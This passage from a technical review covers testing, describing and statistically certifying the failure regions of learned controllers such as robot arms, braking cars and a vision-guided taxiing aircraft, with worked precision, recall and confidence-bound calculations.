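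Other work found less orderly failures. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) examines controllers trained to reach goals on a small grid. A controller may reach one goal reliably but get stuck elsewhere when sent to a nearby goal, even though training treated both alike. The small pendulum networks also had a narrow unsafe strip inside a large safe region.

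Isolated failures can distort the loop's choice of tests as well as the final rule. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) reports that violations also occur in regions where most inputs are safe, so two similar inputs with opposite results may not be near the edge of a larger failure region. ALO-Trees fits its questions to such pairs, so with a trained controller it might run many tests around a single isolated failure.

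### Testing the edge or predicting the rest

Jodat and colleagues compared two ways of choosing tests for 16 requirements. Fifteen concern flight-control and similar models from Lockheed Martin, and one concerns a network router that divides bandwidth among traffic classes with different priorities. None of these systems is a trained neural network. Each test produces a score that is negative if the system failed and further from zero when the result is clearer.

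One strategy runs tests only near the predicted edge. It finds that edge with either a regression tree, which predicts a score at each leaf, or logistic regression, which draws a straight line between passes and failures. The other strategy uses a *surrogate*, a fast model that predicts a test's score without running the system. If the surrogate predicts 8 and its average error is 2, the score is probably between 6 and 10, so the program records a pass without a run. If it predicts −1, the range from −3 to 1 includes both passing and failing scores, so the program runs the system and refits the surrogate. The program maintains seven kinds of surrogate and uses the one that currently has the smallest error. Both strategies end with a rule learner that turns the results into if-then rules, which Jodat and colleagues call a *failure model*.

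| How the program gathers results | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 72% | 88% |
| Near the edge, regression tree | 64% | 85% |
| Near the edge, logistic regression | 62% | 87% |
| Random tests | 57% | 83% |

The surrogate strategy also had the highest average accuracy, 83%. It runs the system only when the predicted score is close to zero, which mostly happens near the edge, so its accuracy is not evidence against testing there. Its advantage is that it also collects many predicted results elsewhere, which take very little computation.

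Some of those predictions are wrong. In the 12 cases where Jodat and colleagues had the resources to check, about 1.4% of results in the data had the wrong label. The program uses the surrogate's average error, and individual errors can be much larger. Predicted passes can help with learning a rule, but an assessor should not count them as tests that the system passed. The resulting rules also miss about one failure in eight.

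Alhazen, an earlier tool, applies the same loop to ordinary programs whose inputs follow a grammar. It fits a decision tree to passing and failing inputs, generates a new input for every path through the tree, runs the program on these inputs and refits the tree. Jodat and colleagues adapted it to numerical inputs and compared it with the surrogate strategy on the four slowest cases, using decision trees for both. The surrogate strategy did slightly better, with 76% precision against 73% and 85% recall against 83%. Researchers have also looked for the edge of the near-collision region in ACAS X. They used dynamic trees, which can update as new results arrive, and described the edge as a geometric shape.

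### Failures caused by impossible inputs

One of the Lockheed Martin models is an autopilot that must reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds. Jodat and colleagues' program learned that the autopilot fails if the pitch wheel is at −28 or lower and the throttle is at 0.1 or lower for the first 300 seconds. An aircraft with its nose down and almost no power cannot climb, so this failure reveals no fault in the autopilot. Jodat and colleagues call such failures *spurious*, because the test breaks an assumption about how people will use the system.

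The researchers collected the rules for which every matching test failed. They found 56 such rules for the autopilot. Using the aircraft's handbook, they confirmed that 47 were spurious, but they could not settle the other nine. For the network router, an expert approved all seven rules as descriptions of overload. Under one rule, quality collapses when the three highest-priority classes of traffic together exceed 75% of their combined maximum. The expert could not have formulated that rule from experience, but the router's source code explained it.

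Spurious failures can make a description look better than it is. A rule that covers all the nose-down climbs may have high recall while missing every real fault, as the stopping-distance formula does for the late-braking car. Selecting rules that always lead to failure does not separate spurious failures from real ones. The car also crashes from every start in the strip that its delay adds, so this method would list that strip as possibly spurious. Telling the two apart requires outside knowledge, such as the braking formula or the aircraft's handbook. Lin and colleagues instead checked that another controller could pass even the hardest starts they tested, which rules out failures that no controller could avoid.

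In *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*, Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) also stress the need to separate faults from broken assumptions. Their program makes small changes to a failing input until the test passes, then derives a readable condition for passing. A simulator can cause false failures too. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a driver-assistance failure as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators used.

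Engineers who exclude spurious failures from the tests still have to handle them in operation, since a pilot can push the nose down by mistake. They can turn a confirmed rule into a limit on the operating domain or a safeguard that blocks the input.

### Loops applied to trained controllers

In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied the loop to π0, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. They varied the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint in three tasks, such as picking up a block. They ran all 2,331 combinations on the real robot, at about a minute each, and used the recorded results to simulate testing with only 100 trials, choosing 30 at random and the rest by active learning. The loop typically matched the best accuracy of random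 testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials.

The resulting model predicts how well the robot will do in each combination of factors, but nobody has yet turned it into a readable rule. A fairly simple rule might work, because when the researchers changed two factors at once, performance fell by roughly the sum of the losses from changing each one alone.

Other recent methods search for failures without describing the region where they occur. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a surrogate to search for failures of controllers trained by reinforcement learning. It warns against relying on failures recorded during training, because the finished controller may handle those cases correctly. It therefore reruns every case on the final version. Lin and colleagues tested difficult starts first and spread their tests widely. They found the first failure of the pole-balancing controller after 63 tests on average, compared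 with 492 for random testing. Three methods guided mainly by the controller's reward needed more than 1,600, because every successful run earned the same reward and so the reward could not guide the search. The surrogate strategy of Jodat and colleagues would have the same problem if its score did not distinguish a narrow success from an easy one.

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) comes closer to a readable description by giving a formula for the friction at which a robot arm has an even chance of moving an object of a given mass. However, the formula describes a hand-written control script. Kim also tested seven trained models on a separate set of 68 scenarios, and they failed all of them, so that set contained no boundary between success and failure to locate.

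### Why chosen tests misstate the failure rate

Concentrating tests near the edge also changes the measured success rate. In Kim's experiments, the scripted controller succeeded in 33.3% of 10,000 evenly spread tests and in 63.9% of another 10,000 near the edge. The pooled rate of 48.6% depends on how many tests of each kind Kim chose to run.

The same happens with the late-braking car. It crashed in four of the seven tests that halved the gap at 20 m/s, or 57%, although it crashes from only 40% of the distances at that speed. With more halvings, the share of crashes would approach one half almost wherever the edge was.

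Engineers can correct for this by choosing tests at random with known, unequal probabilities, then giving less weight to results from conditions they tested more often than those conditions occur. *Active Testing* (2021) shows that such weighting gives unbiased estimates, and it sets a minimum probability of selection for every case so that no weight becomes extreme. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) refines the likely edge of the failure region for a neural network that detects runways, and also estimates the failure probability with weighted samples. ALO-Trees does not allow this correction because it always runs the highest-scoring candidate, which leaves every other candidate with no chance of selection.

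Weighting also cannot make up for having too few tests away from the edge. Suppose 10% of operating conditions lie near the edge, and engineers draw 900 tests from these and 100 from the rest. If 450 of the first group and one of the second fail, the raw failure rate is 45.1%. The weighted rate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9%. The estimate for the other 90% of conditions is based on a single failure in 100 tests, yet those are the conditions where an assessor most needs to know how many failures the description has missed. To measure those missed failures, engineers need a separate and much larger set of random tests from realistic operating conditions.

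## Whether people can read and check the description

Random tests can show how many failures a description misses, but only if somebody can tell which situations it covers. A description is *interpretable* here if an assessor can tell from it alone whether it covers a given situation, and can judge whether the rule makes physical sense. For example, the late-braking car's rule is "v above 15 and d below v + v²/10". An assessor who knows the speed v and the distance d can apply it with a calculator, and can recognise v²/10 as the braking distance and the extra v as the distance travelled during one second of delay.

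A short description may not be interpretable. For example, "dense clusters of obstacles" in the robot hazard table is too vague to apply. An interpretable description may also be inaccurate. "The car crashes above 25 m/s" is clear but misses 58% of the car's failure region. A list of several thousand small rectangles could trace that region almost exactly, and a computer could look up any state in it, but nobody reading the list would notice the one-second delay.

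### Counting terms and rating rules

Most studies measure interpretability by size, for example by counting the nodes in a tree or, for the grammar-based trees, the steps needed to build an expression. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) turns a learned controller into a few rules, each with a region of states and a formula for the action there. It uses a more detailed measure of size, which adds up the conditions that define the regions, the coefficients in those conditions, and the coefficients in the action formulas. For a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the total is 6 + 5 + 5 = 16.

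If v² is available as a ready-made quantity, the late-braking car's failure description has six coefficients and three conditions, so its size by the same count is 9. Size measures how much there is to read, but it doesn't measure whether the reader knows what the terms refer to. If someone replaced "speed" and "distance" with "internal feature 480" and "internal feature 35", the size would still be 9, but an assessor could no longer apply the rule.

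Lopez-Miguel and colleagues therefore added a 15-question questionnaire, with each question scored from 1 to 5. One question is whether the regions match physically meaningful situations. Another is how easily someone could diagnose a failure. A set of rules gets a 5 on this question if people can trace failures to decisions in specific regions and work out the cause with moderate effort, and a 1 if they would have to study the whole set. For the car in the valley, ORCAID's rules scored 4.7 on it, against 2.2 for an ordinary decision tree. For a simulated running robot, the ordinary tree had the higher average over all questions (3.0 against 2.6), although it controlled the robot much worse.

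The raters were six language models, and the researchers left a survey of people for later. Also, the diagnosis question involves reasoning from a past failure back to a rule, whereas an assessor has to reason from the rule to the situations that will fail.

Rules with meaningful terms allow some physical checks that would be impossible with rules about unnamed internal features. For example, a simulated swimmer made of jointed links should move equally well whichever way it bends. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored the conditions of rules for some body positions and made the controller follow the resulting rules in the mirrored positions. In 61% of their searches, they found a mirrored rule that raised the swimmer's reward, which suggests that the controller had not fully learned the symmetry.

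### Applying a rule and working out its consequences

Experiments with people suggest that rules in formal logic are harder to check than their size implies. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people rules for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each rule, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey it. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing.

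Participants saw rules presented as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Neither the format nor the length of the rule, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, made a significant difference. Participants tended to approve rules, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed the team to lose. Wrongly approving a rule is the more dangerous mistake for a safety assessor. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

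In a study by Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, 34 people calculated what a driving controller would do from a set of input values. They were more accurate and much faster when the controller was a decision tree than when it was a small neural network. They did about as well with the tree written out as a paragraph as with the tree itself.

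The difference in tasks probably explains much of the difference in results. Paleja and colleagues asked people to apply a rule to one case, whereas Siu and colleagues asked them to work out everything a rule allows. Readers of a failure description mostly need to do the first, easier task, because each leaf already contains the outcome.

### Finding variables for camera images

Both studies used inputs with names, such as the distance to the next car, but a camera supplies only pixels. The taxiing aircraft's network receives pictures of 360 × 200 pixels with three colour values each, or 216,000 numbers per picture. A program might learn that the aircraft fails when the red value of a certain pixel is above 0.6. But a cloud or a slight turn can change that value, so an assessor could not picture the situation or explain why it is dangerous.

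Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, searched for failures among the aircraft's states instead of among its pictures:

1. They chose 101 values each for the distance from the centreline, the position along the runway and the heading, which gives about a million states.
2. For each state, a flight simulator drew the picture, the network made its estimates, and the steering formula gave the turn.
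3. Working backwards in time, a program calculated how close the aircraft would come to leaving the runway from each state, and marked the states from which it would leave.
4. The researchers looked at pictures from the failing states and tried to find out what had gone wrong.

The program needs only one picture per state, no matter how many paths pass through that state. The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, while simulating a separate run from every state would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. The result is an approximation because the program doesn't check what the network does between the chosen states.

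They applied the same method to a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal in an office using a camera. Its state has five variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning speed. That gives about 24 million grid states, and the calculation took 6.5 days. A starting state counts as failing if the robot hits something before reaching the goal.

Chakraborty and Bansal isolated the failures caused by the aircraft's vision by repeating the calculation with perfect estimates and comparing the two regions. Most of the additional failures were near the edges of the runway, when the aircraft faced away from the centreline and the camera saw little of the runway. More of them were on the right, because the camera is on the right wing and has a narrower view of the runway from that side. The robot clipped table corners and chair legs, tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow,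 and sometimes drove into a particular wall or a glass door.

The researchers also tested some of their explanations by changing the picture. When they covered the side marking that had misled the aircraft with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft stayed on the runway. When they recoloured the wall to match another wall, the robot's network chose a better route. These experiments are good evidence that the marking and the wall's colour mattered in those cases. But people had to think of each explanation and test it by hand, and Chakraborty and Bansal leave automating this analysis to future work.

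The description "110 m along the runway, right of the centreline and heading further right" is easy to check, but it applies to only one runway in one kind of light. The description "a side marking that resembles the centreline" could apply at other airports, but somebody has to decide which markings resemble it. The study does not report what share of the failing states each explanation covers, although the grid would have allowed that count.

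Bansal's group has since automated part of the analysis. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) uses one AI model to write a probable cause for each recorded failure and another to sort the causes into named groups. A language model judged that the causes agreed with those of human experts in 76% of a kitchen robot's simulated failures and 57% of its real ones. However, the recordings contain only failures, so they don't show how often the same circumstances end well, and nobody can calculate a group's precision from them. Also, some groups, such as "Perception & State Awareness Failures", are kinds of cause that an assessor could not recognise before the failure happens.

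### Describing a network's internal features in words

Another source of variables is the network itself. Rogers, Lin and Brown looked for internal signs of failure in OpenVLA in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (October 2026). OpenVLA is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera pictures and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran it 50 times on each of ten simulated household tasks. It succeeded in 51.6% of the 500 runs, with rates ranging from 12% for putting two moka pots (stovetop coffee makers) on a stove to 80% for putting a book in a desk organiser.

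They then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal activity as a combination of 2,048 *features*, at most 64 of which are active at any moment. For each feature, they took the 30 runs in which it was most strongly active over 40 consecutive steps and counted the successes. One of the 30 runs for feature 480 succeeded, compared with 28 for feature 1578.

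A program extracted the part of each run where a feature's activity rose, and a vision-language model described what the robot was doing there. The researchers tested each description by giving it to another model, which had to predict from the words alone how active the feature would be in new clips. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The descriptions averaged 0.76 over 12 combinations of feature and task, compared with 0.58 when the researchers swapped descriptions between features.

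| Feature | Task | What the robot is doing, according to the description | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | two moka pots on the stove | closing in on a pot but failing to lift it | 0.56 |
| 480 | stove on, then pot on the stove | moving towards the pot's handle without holding the pot | 0.72 |
| 480 | mug into the microwave | moving the mug towards the open microwave | 0.65 |
| 850 | two moka pots on the stove | approaching a pot with an open gripper | 0.42 |
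| 1671 | two cans into the basket | carrying a can to the basket and putting it in | 1.00 |

Feature 480 accompanies a stalled grasp in the moka pot tasks, but in the microwave task it accompanies what the describing model classed as ordinary progress. An assessor who had learned the feature's meaning from the moka pot tasks would misread it there. The description of feature 850 was worse than guessing. Rogers and colleagues treat individual descriptions as hypotheses, and the features as markers of success or failure rather than causes.

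Some of the features with very low success rates may also have little to do with failure. For features 850, 467 and 35, all 30 runs came from the two-pot task, where only 6 of the 50 runs succeeded. Thirty runs picked at random from those 50 would include at most one success about 3% of the time. Among 2,048 features, a few such cases could easily occur by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for feature 480, because its 30 runs came from four tasks.

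Together, the features give some warning of failure. With a medium alarm threshold, a predictor based on them raised the alarm in 55% of failing runs before the robot's chance of recovering fell to almost zero. It also raised the alarm in 25% of successful runs. An operator could use such an alarm without understanding any single feature, but an assessor who wants to know beforehand which kitchens are unsuitable for the robot would still need a description in words.

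### Whether descriptions help people predict errors

A description that sounds convincing can still be wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with a network that detects objects in photographs. Two programs, DOMINO and PLANESPOT, sorted the photographs into groups on which the network made many errors. Fifteen computer science students looked at 20 pictures from each group and described the kind of picture on which the network does badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected new pictures matching each description and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object in general.

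| Pictures shown to the readers | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| Groups from PLANESPOT | 49% |
| Groups from DOMINO | 73% |

Only DOMINO's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of the two programs' groups. The programs look for errors, so they may pick out the few pictures of broccoli on pizza that the network gets wrong and leave out many that it gets right. The description then fits the group very well but has low precision on the full set of such pictures. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool that addresses this by collecting all the examples that match a description, so engineers can test the description on all of them.

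Readers also disagreed about what they saw. Three people described each group, and they all gave the same description for only 25% of the groups and three different ones for 30%. Evaluations that only ask people which tool they prefer can't reveal such problems. All four participants in a study of the debugging tool *HiBug2* (2025) preferred it to an older version, but this does not show whether the error groups they found were real.

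Even a correct description does not always help the person who reads it. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had 225 people spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw warnings about cases where the AI was often wrong, for example that it confuses two kinds of woodpecker 80% of the time. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that the warnings were true.

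In the review and bird tasks, but not the satellite image task, people who had both the AI and the warnings did significantly better than people working alone. They did not do significantly better overall than people who had the AI without warnings in any of the three tasks. The warnings clearly helped with one pair of woodpeckers, which people could tell apart once they stopped trusting the AI. They did not help with short reviews, probably because knowing that the AI is unreliable on them does not help people tell whether a review is fake. An operator who can stop the vehicle or switch to a fallback has an easier choice, because they can act on the warning alone.

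The warnings appeared next to the cases they applied to, so participants never had to decide whether a case fell under a description. None of these experiments had people read a description of a controller's failures and then predict which new starting states would fail. Such an experiment would be simple to run. Assessors would read the description and predict the outcome for a set of unseen starting states, and researchers would compare those predictions with simulated runs. They could judge whether the description is clear from how well the assessors agree with one another, and whether it is useful from the errors they make.

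### Explaining an opaque controller or using a readable one

Paleja and colleagues, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, think engineers should avoid the problem by not using opaque controllers. Their main argument is that nobody can guarantee that an explanation made afterwards is accurate for every state, so it can mislead people about the controller. If the controller is itself a small tree, the reader can see exactly what it will do.

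They also argue that a readable controller need not perform worse. They trained decision trees directly by reinforcement learning, with a simple formula for the action at each leaf. In six simulated tasks, the trees matched or outperformed neural networks with far more parameters. On a simulated motorway, a tree with four leaves and 49 parameters completed ten test runs without hard braking or unsafe lane changes. A network with 71,426 parameters braked hard twice, made three unsafe lane changes, and once stopped so much harder that the study counts it as a collision. However, ten runs are too few to establish a difference. Another four-leaf tree, with simpler formulas, made 30 unsafe lane changes.

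The best argument for explaining opaque controllers is that many tasks have no readable alternative. Cabrera and colleagues point out that readable models may not work for complex inputs such as images. They also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see more of a model's workings were worse at noticing its errors, because they had too much information to take in. The motorway trees received 19 ready-made numbers, such as the distances and speeds of nearby cars. On a real road, a vision system, probably a neural network, would have to estimate many of them.

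The taxiing aircraft's controller is already readable in this sense, because anyone can check the one-line formula that steers the aircraft using the network's estimates. But the failures that Chakraborty and Bansal traced to vision came from the network that supplies those estimates, so reading the formula would not have revealed them.

Rudin's objection also has less force against a failure description than against an explanation of how a network reasons, because engineers can observe whether a run fails more easily than they can observe a network's reasons. If a description gives the wrong outcome for some starting state, a test from that state will show the error, even if no one understands the network. Users of a readable controller need a failure description too, because the controller's own tree does not show where it fails, as with the late-braking car.

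## What a failure description can certify

A manufacturer who wants approval for a learned controller with known failures can build an argument on a failure description:

1. These conditions describe the controller's failures.
2. The system will avoid these conditions or survive them.
3. Everywhere else, the system is safe enough.

If all three premises are true, an authority has good reason to approve the system.

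The premise that the conditions "describe the failures" can mean that the system fails whenever the conditions hold (100% precision) or that every failure meets the conditions (100% recall). Only full recall implies that the system is safe everywhere else. Engineers usually have better evidence of precision, since they can run new tests inside the described region and count the failures. Having established precision, they can easily make the mistake of reasoning as if they had established recall.

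The argument depends mostly on the premise that the system is safe enough outside the described conditions. A description that includes many conditions the system could handle endangers no one, because the system only avoids them unnecessarily. If the system were safe enough across its whole operating domain, the manufacturer would need no description. The system must also avoid or survive the described conditions, but that is easier to check because engineers know which conditions to test.

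### A precise rule and a complete one

For the late-braking car, consider the rule "v above 15 and d below 60". It covers a rectangle of 15 × 60 = 900, out of a whole space of 4,500. The car crashes if d is below v + v²/10, which reaches 60 m at 20 m/s. The failures inside the rectangle therefore have two parts:

- from 15 to 20 m/s, an area of (20² − 15²)/2 + (20³ − 15³)/30 = 241.7;
- from 20 to 30 m/s, where every start within 60 m fails, an area of 10 × 60 = 600.

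Together they total 841.7, so the rule's precision is 841.7/900 = 93.5%. The whole failure region has an area of 1,237.5, so its recall is 841.7/1,237.5 = 68%. The other 395.8 lies in the 3,600 the rule leaves out, so 11% of the supposedly safe space still fails. Some of these crashes are severe. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 61 m from the obstacle, is outside the rule but hits it at about 24 m/s.

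Engineers could easily arrive at this rule. If all their tests above 15 m/s started within 60 m of the obstacle, and all their slower tests started more than 22.5 m away, the rule would cover every crash they had seen.

Two cruder rules, "v up to 15 and d below 22.5" and "v above 15 and d below 120", together cover every failure. The car needs more distance the faster it goes, so the worst case under each rule is the highest speed it covers. The car needs 22.5 m at 15 m/s and 30 + 90 = 120 m at 30 m/s. However, the rules cover an area of 15 × 22.5 + 15 × 120 = 2,137.5, or 47.5% of the space, although only 27.5% of it fails.

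| | The 60-metre rule | The two cruder rules |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the space described | 20% | 47.5% |
| Precision | 93.5% | 57.9% |
| Recall | 68% | 100% |
| Share of the remaining space that fails | 11% | 0% |

An assessor who chose between the descriptions by precision would pick the wrong one. The cruder rules support approval, but they require a car at 16 m/s to stay 120 m from any obstacle when it needs only 41.6 m. Adding more rules reduces this excess. For example, splitting the faster range at 22.5 m/s, with a limit of 73.1 m below that speed, reduces the described share to 39.7%.

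The cruder rules are complete because of the braking formula. No set of crashes, however large, would have shown that 120 m was enough.

### What a good fit to known failures leaves open

One objection is that a description fitted to thousands of failures can hardly have missed much. This can be true if the failures are a random sample from operation. Engineers can then hold some of them back, fit the description to the rest, and estimate recall from the share of held-back failures that it covers. But they also need to know how often the system fails at all. The *residual failure rate*, which is how often the system fails in operation outside the described region, is

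failure rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − share of operation inside the described region).

For the late-braking car and the 60-metre rule, with all starts equally likely, this gives 0.275 × 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.11, the same 11% as before. A system that fails once in a million starts could be safe enough outside its failure description even if that description has poor recall.

Most of the failures used to learn descriptions are not a random sample. The ACAS X near collisions, for example, came from a targeted search. Having many failures doesn't help if the search never covered the regions where the others occur.

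Aviation already accepts lists of hazards that nobody has proved complete, so a learned controller should not need a proof of completeness either. But an aircraft's list starts from its known functions, and a description learned from failures has no such starting point. The manufacturer therefore needs some other evidence about what the description leaves out, even if only statistical.

### Three kinds of certificate

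Depending on the evidence, a failure description can support three different certificates.

| Certificate | Conclusion about starts outside the described region | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | none of them fails | a real system that departs from the model |
| Statistical bound | at most a stated share fails, with a stated confidence | operation that differs from the tests |
| List of known failures | none | a change to the controller that removes the failures |

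A proof requires an over-approximation, such as either of the two cruder rules for the car. Engineers can calculate one if they have a formula for the dynamics and the controller is small enough. The certificate should name the model and the length of time the proof covers, since a proof for five steps does not rule out a failure at the sixth.

A statistical bound needs no formula and applies to the real system or a detailed simulator. It allows for some failures outside the description, and the assessor has to compare their rate with the tolerable rate for that hazard.

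Most learned descriptions, including the ACAS X tree, are effectively lists of known failures. Engineers can use such a list to reproduce the failures, retrain the controller on them or record them as open problems. An authority can refuse approval if a listed condition is common and its effects are severe, but it can't grant approval based on the list alone.

### Deriving the statistical bound

Suppose the residual failure rate is p, and engineers run n independent tests outside the described region. The probability that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely such a clean result becomes. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a clean result has a probability of exactly 5%:

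(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. This means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would have no failures.

If one test fails, the engineers look for the value of p at which one failure or none has a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 4.74/n.

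For 3,000 tests that is 0.16%.

The bound also rises if engineers choose what to certify after seeing the results. Suppose they run 3,000 tests in each of a tree's 16 leaves and then pick a leaf without failures. If every leaf had a true failure rate of 0.1%, each would have a 5% chance of showing no failures, and the chance that at least one showed none would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%. To correct for this, the engineers divide the 5% by 16, which raises the bound from 0.1% to −ln(0.05/16)/3,000 = 0.19%.

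| Result | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 tests, no failures | 0.10% |
| 3,000 tests, one failure | 0.16% |
| no failures in the best of 16 leaves, with 3,000 tests in each | 0.19% |

Only tests that start outside the described region count toward the bound on the failure rate there. If engineers draw 3,000 starting states from operation and a fifth of them fall inside the region, 2,400 remain, and if none of those fail, the bound is 0.125%.

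Refuting a bad description takes far fewer tests than confirming a good one. If all starts are equally likely, 30 random tests outside the 60-metre rule have a 97% chance of producing at least one crash. Anyone who proposes a description as a basis for approval can run that many tests.

The bound comes entirely from the new tests, so it is equally valid whether engineers learned the description from failures or guessed it. But the description determines which region they test, and a good one excludes failures that would otherwise weaken the bound. Of 3,000 tests spread evenly over the car's whole space, about 825 would end in a crash. If engineers ran all 3,000 outside the 60-metre rule, about 330 would end in a crash, and if they ran them outside the two cruder rules, none would.

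A developer can also exploit such a certificate by describing so much of the space as dangerous that the controller has almost nowhere left to fail. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the similar possibility that developers have already calibrated classifiers to pass the zero-failure test. A certificate should therefore include the share of operation that the described region removes.

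### Conditions on the tests

The tests must be fresh, meaning that nobody has used them to learn or adjust the description. If one of 3,000 fresh tests fails, engineers can either accept the bound of 0.16% or extend the description to cover the failure and run another 3,000 fresh tests. They can't extend the description and still claim 0.1% from the old tests, because they have now used those tests to adjust it.

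Engineers must sample test inputs from the same distribution that the controller will meet in operation. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, shows how strict this condition is. In one example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, where it stops doing its normal job. If that combination never occurs in the operating records but occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail there despite its excellent record. In another example, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

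A restriction based on the description can change the mix of starting conditions. If cars slow to 15 m/s to stay out of the described region, they will spend more time at that speed, so engineers should run the tests with the restriction in force.

The controller and the description must also stay unchanged. A retrained controller may fail in new places, so its predecessor's clean record does not automatically apply to it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) restricts its results to the periods between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment.

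Ladkin adds that engineers must detect every failure, including those that other failures mask. For the robot that visits numbered tiles, counting completed runs as successes would break this condition, because many completed runs included collisions. Failures are also difficult to detect when a monitor overrides a vehicle's planned actions. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, nobody has observed what would have happened without braking. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers can reconstruct the missing outcome in simulation, but the result then depends on the simulation model.

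Finally, the tests must be independent. Patel and Jung tested whether object detectors that use laser scans of the road kept their share of wrong detections below various limits. Consecutive scans in one of their datasets were half a second apart and showed nearly the same scene. Of 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted every scan as a separate test, but only 5 did when they counted each continuous recording as one test. At a limit of 1%, they needed at least 299 recordings to choose a detector's threshold and another 368 to check it, but the dataset had 150.

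*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops cautious bounds for tests that may depend on one another. Salako and Muhammad calculate that if an assessor has any doubt about independence, a longer run without failures at first raises the confidence the assessor can justify, but eventually lowers it towards zero. A very long run without failures may only mean that easy conditions have persisted, as when a car drives for weeks on dry roads.

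### One failure in a billion hours

For the strictest aviation target, the same formula requires about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years of continuous operation. Ladkin's table gives 4.6 billion hours at 99% confidence. Testing many copies at once doesn't shorten the test enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that fails once in ten billion hours on average. With ten copies running, the first failure would take about 114,000 years.

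Repairing each failure as it turns up does not solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate fell as its developers removed six bugs. The developers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. Engineers who extend a failure description after every new failure would face the same wait, because the remaining failures become rarer each time.

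Simulation can supply the hours, since ten thousand computers, each running at a thousand times real speed, would simulate three billion hours of flight in twelve and a half days. But the resulting bound applies to the simulated aircraft in simulated traffic. To apply it to real flights, engineers would have to show that the simulator omits almost nothing that could cause a failure even once in a billion hours, which is as hard as the original problem.

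Ordinary flight software is approved without the three billion hours of running demanded of learned controllers. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that rigorous development and checking give assessors confidence that faults are rare, so they infer that failures will be rare too. If an assessor is 90% confident that a program has no faults, the chance that it never fails is at least 90%, however long it runs.

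A manufacturer can't apply this reasoning to the whole operating domain of a learned controller that has a failure description, because the description lists faults. The manufacturer would have to argue that the controller is faultless outside the described region. A proof could show that for the system as the proof models it. Without a proof, the manufacturer would need another reason for confidence. The usual one, tracing each part of the program to a written requirement, does not work for a network's weights.

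Prior confidence reduces the amount of testing less than one might hope. Salako and Muhammad use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which combines test results with the few prior beliefs an assessor can justify and assumes the worst about everything else. In their example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1.09 in ten billion. To reach 95% confidence in a rate of one in a billion, their formula then requires about 840 million failure-free hours, if each test lasts an hour. If the assessor starts out only 50% confident, the requirement is 3.3 billion hours, slightly more than with no prior belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests basing the initial confidence on how many similar systems, approved in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults, but few learned controllers have such a history.

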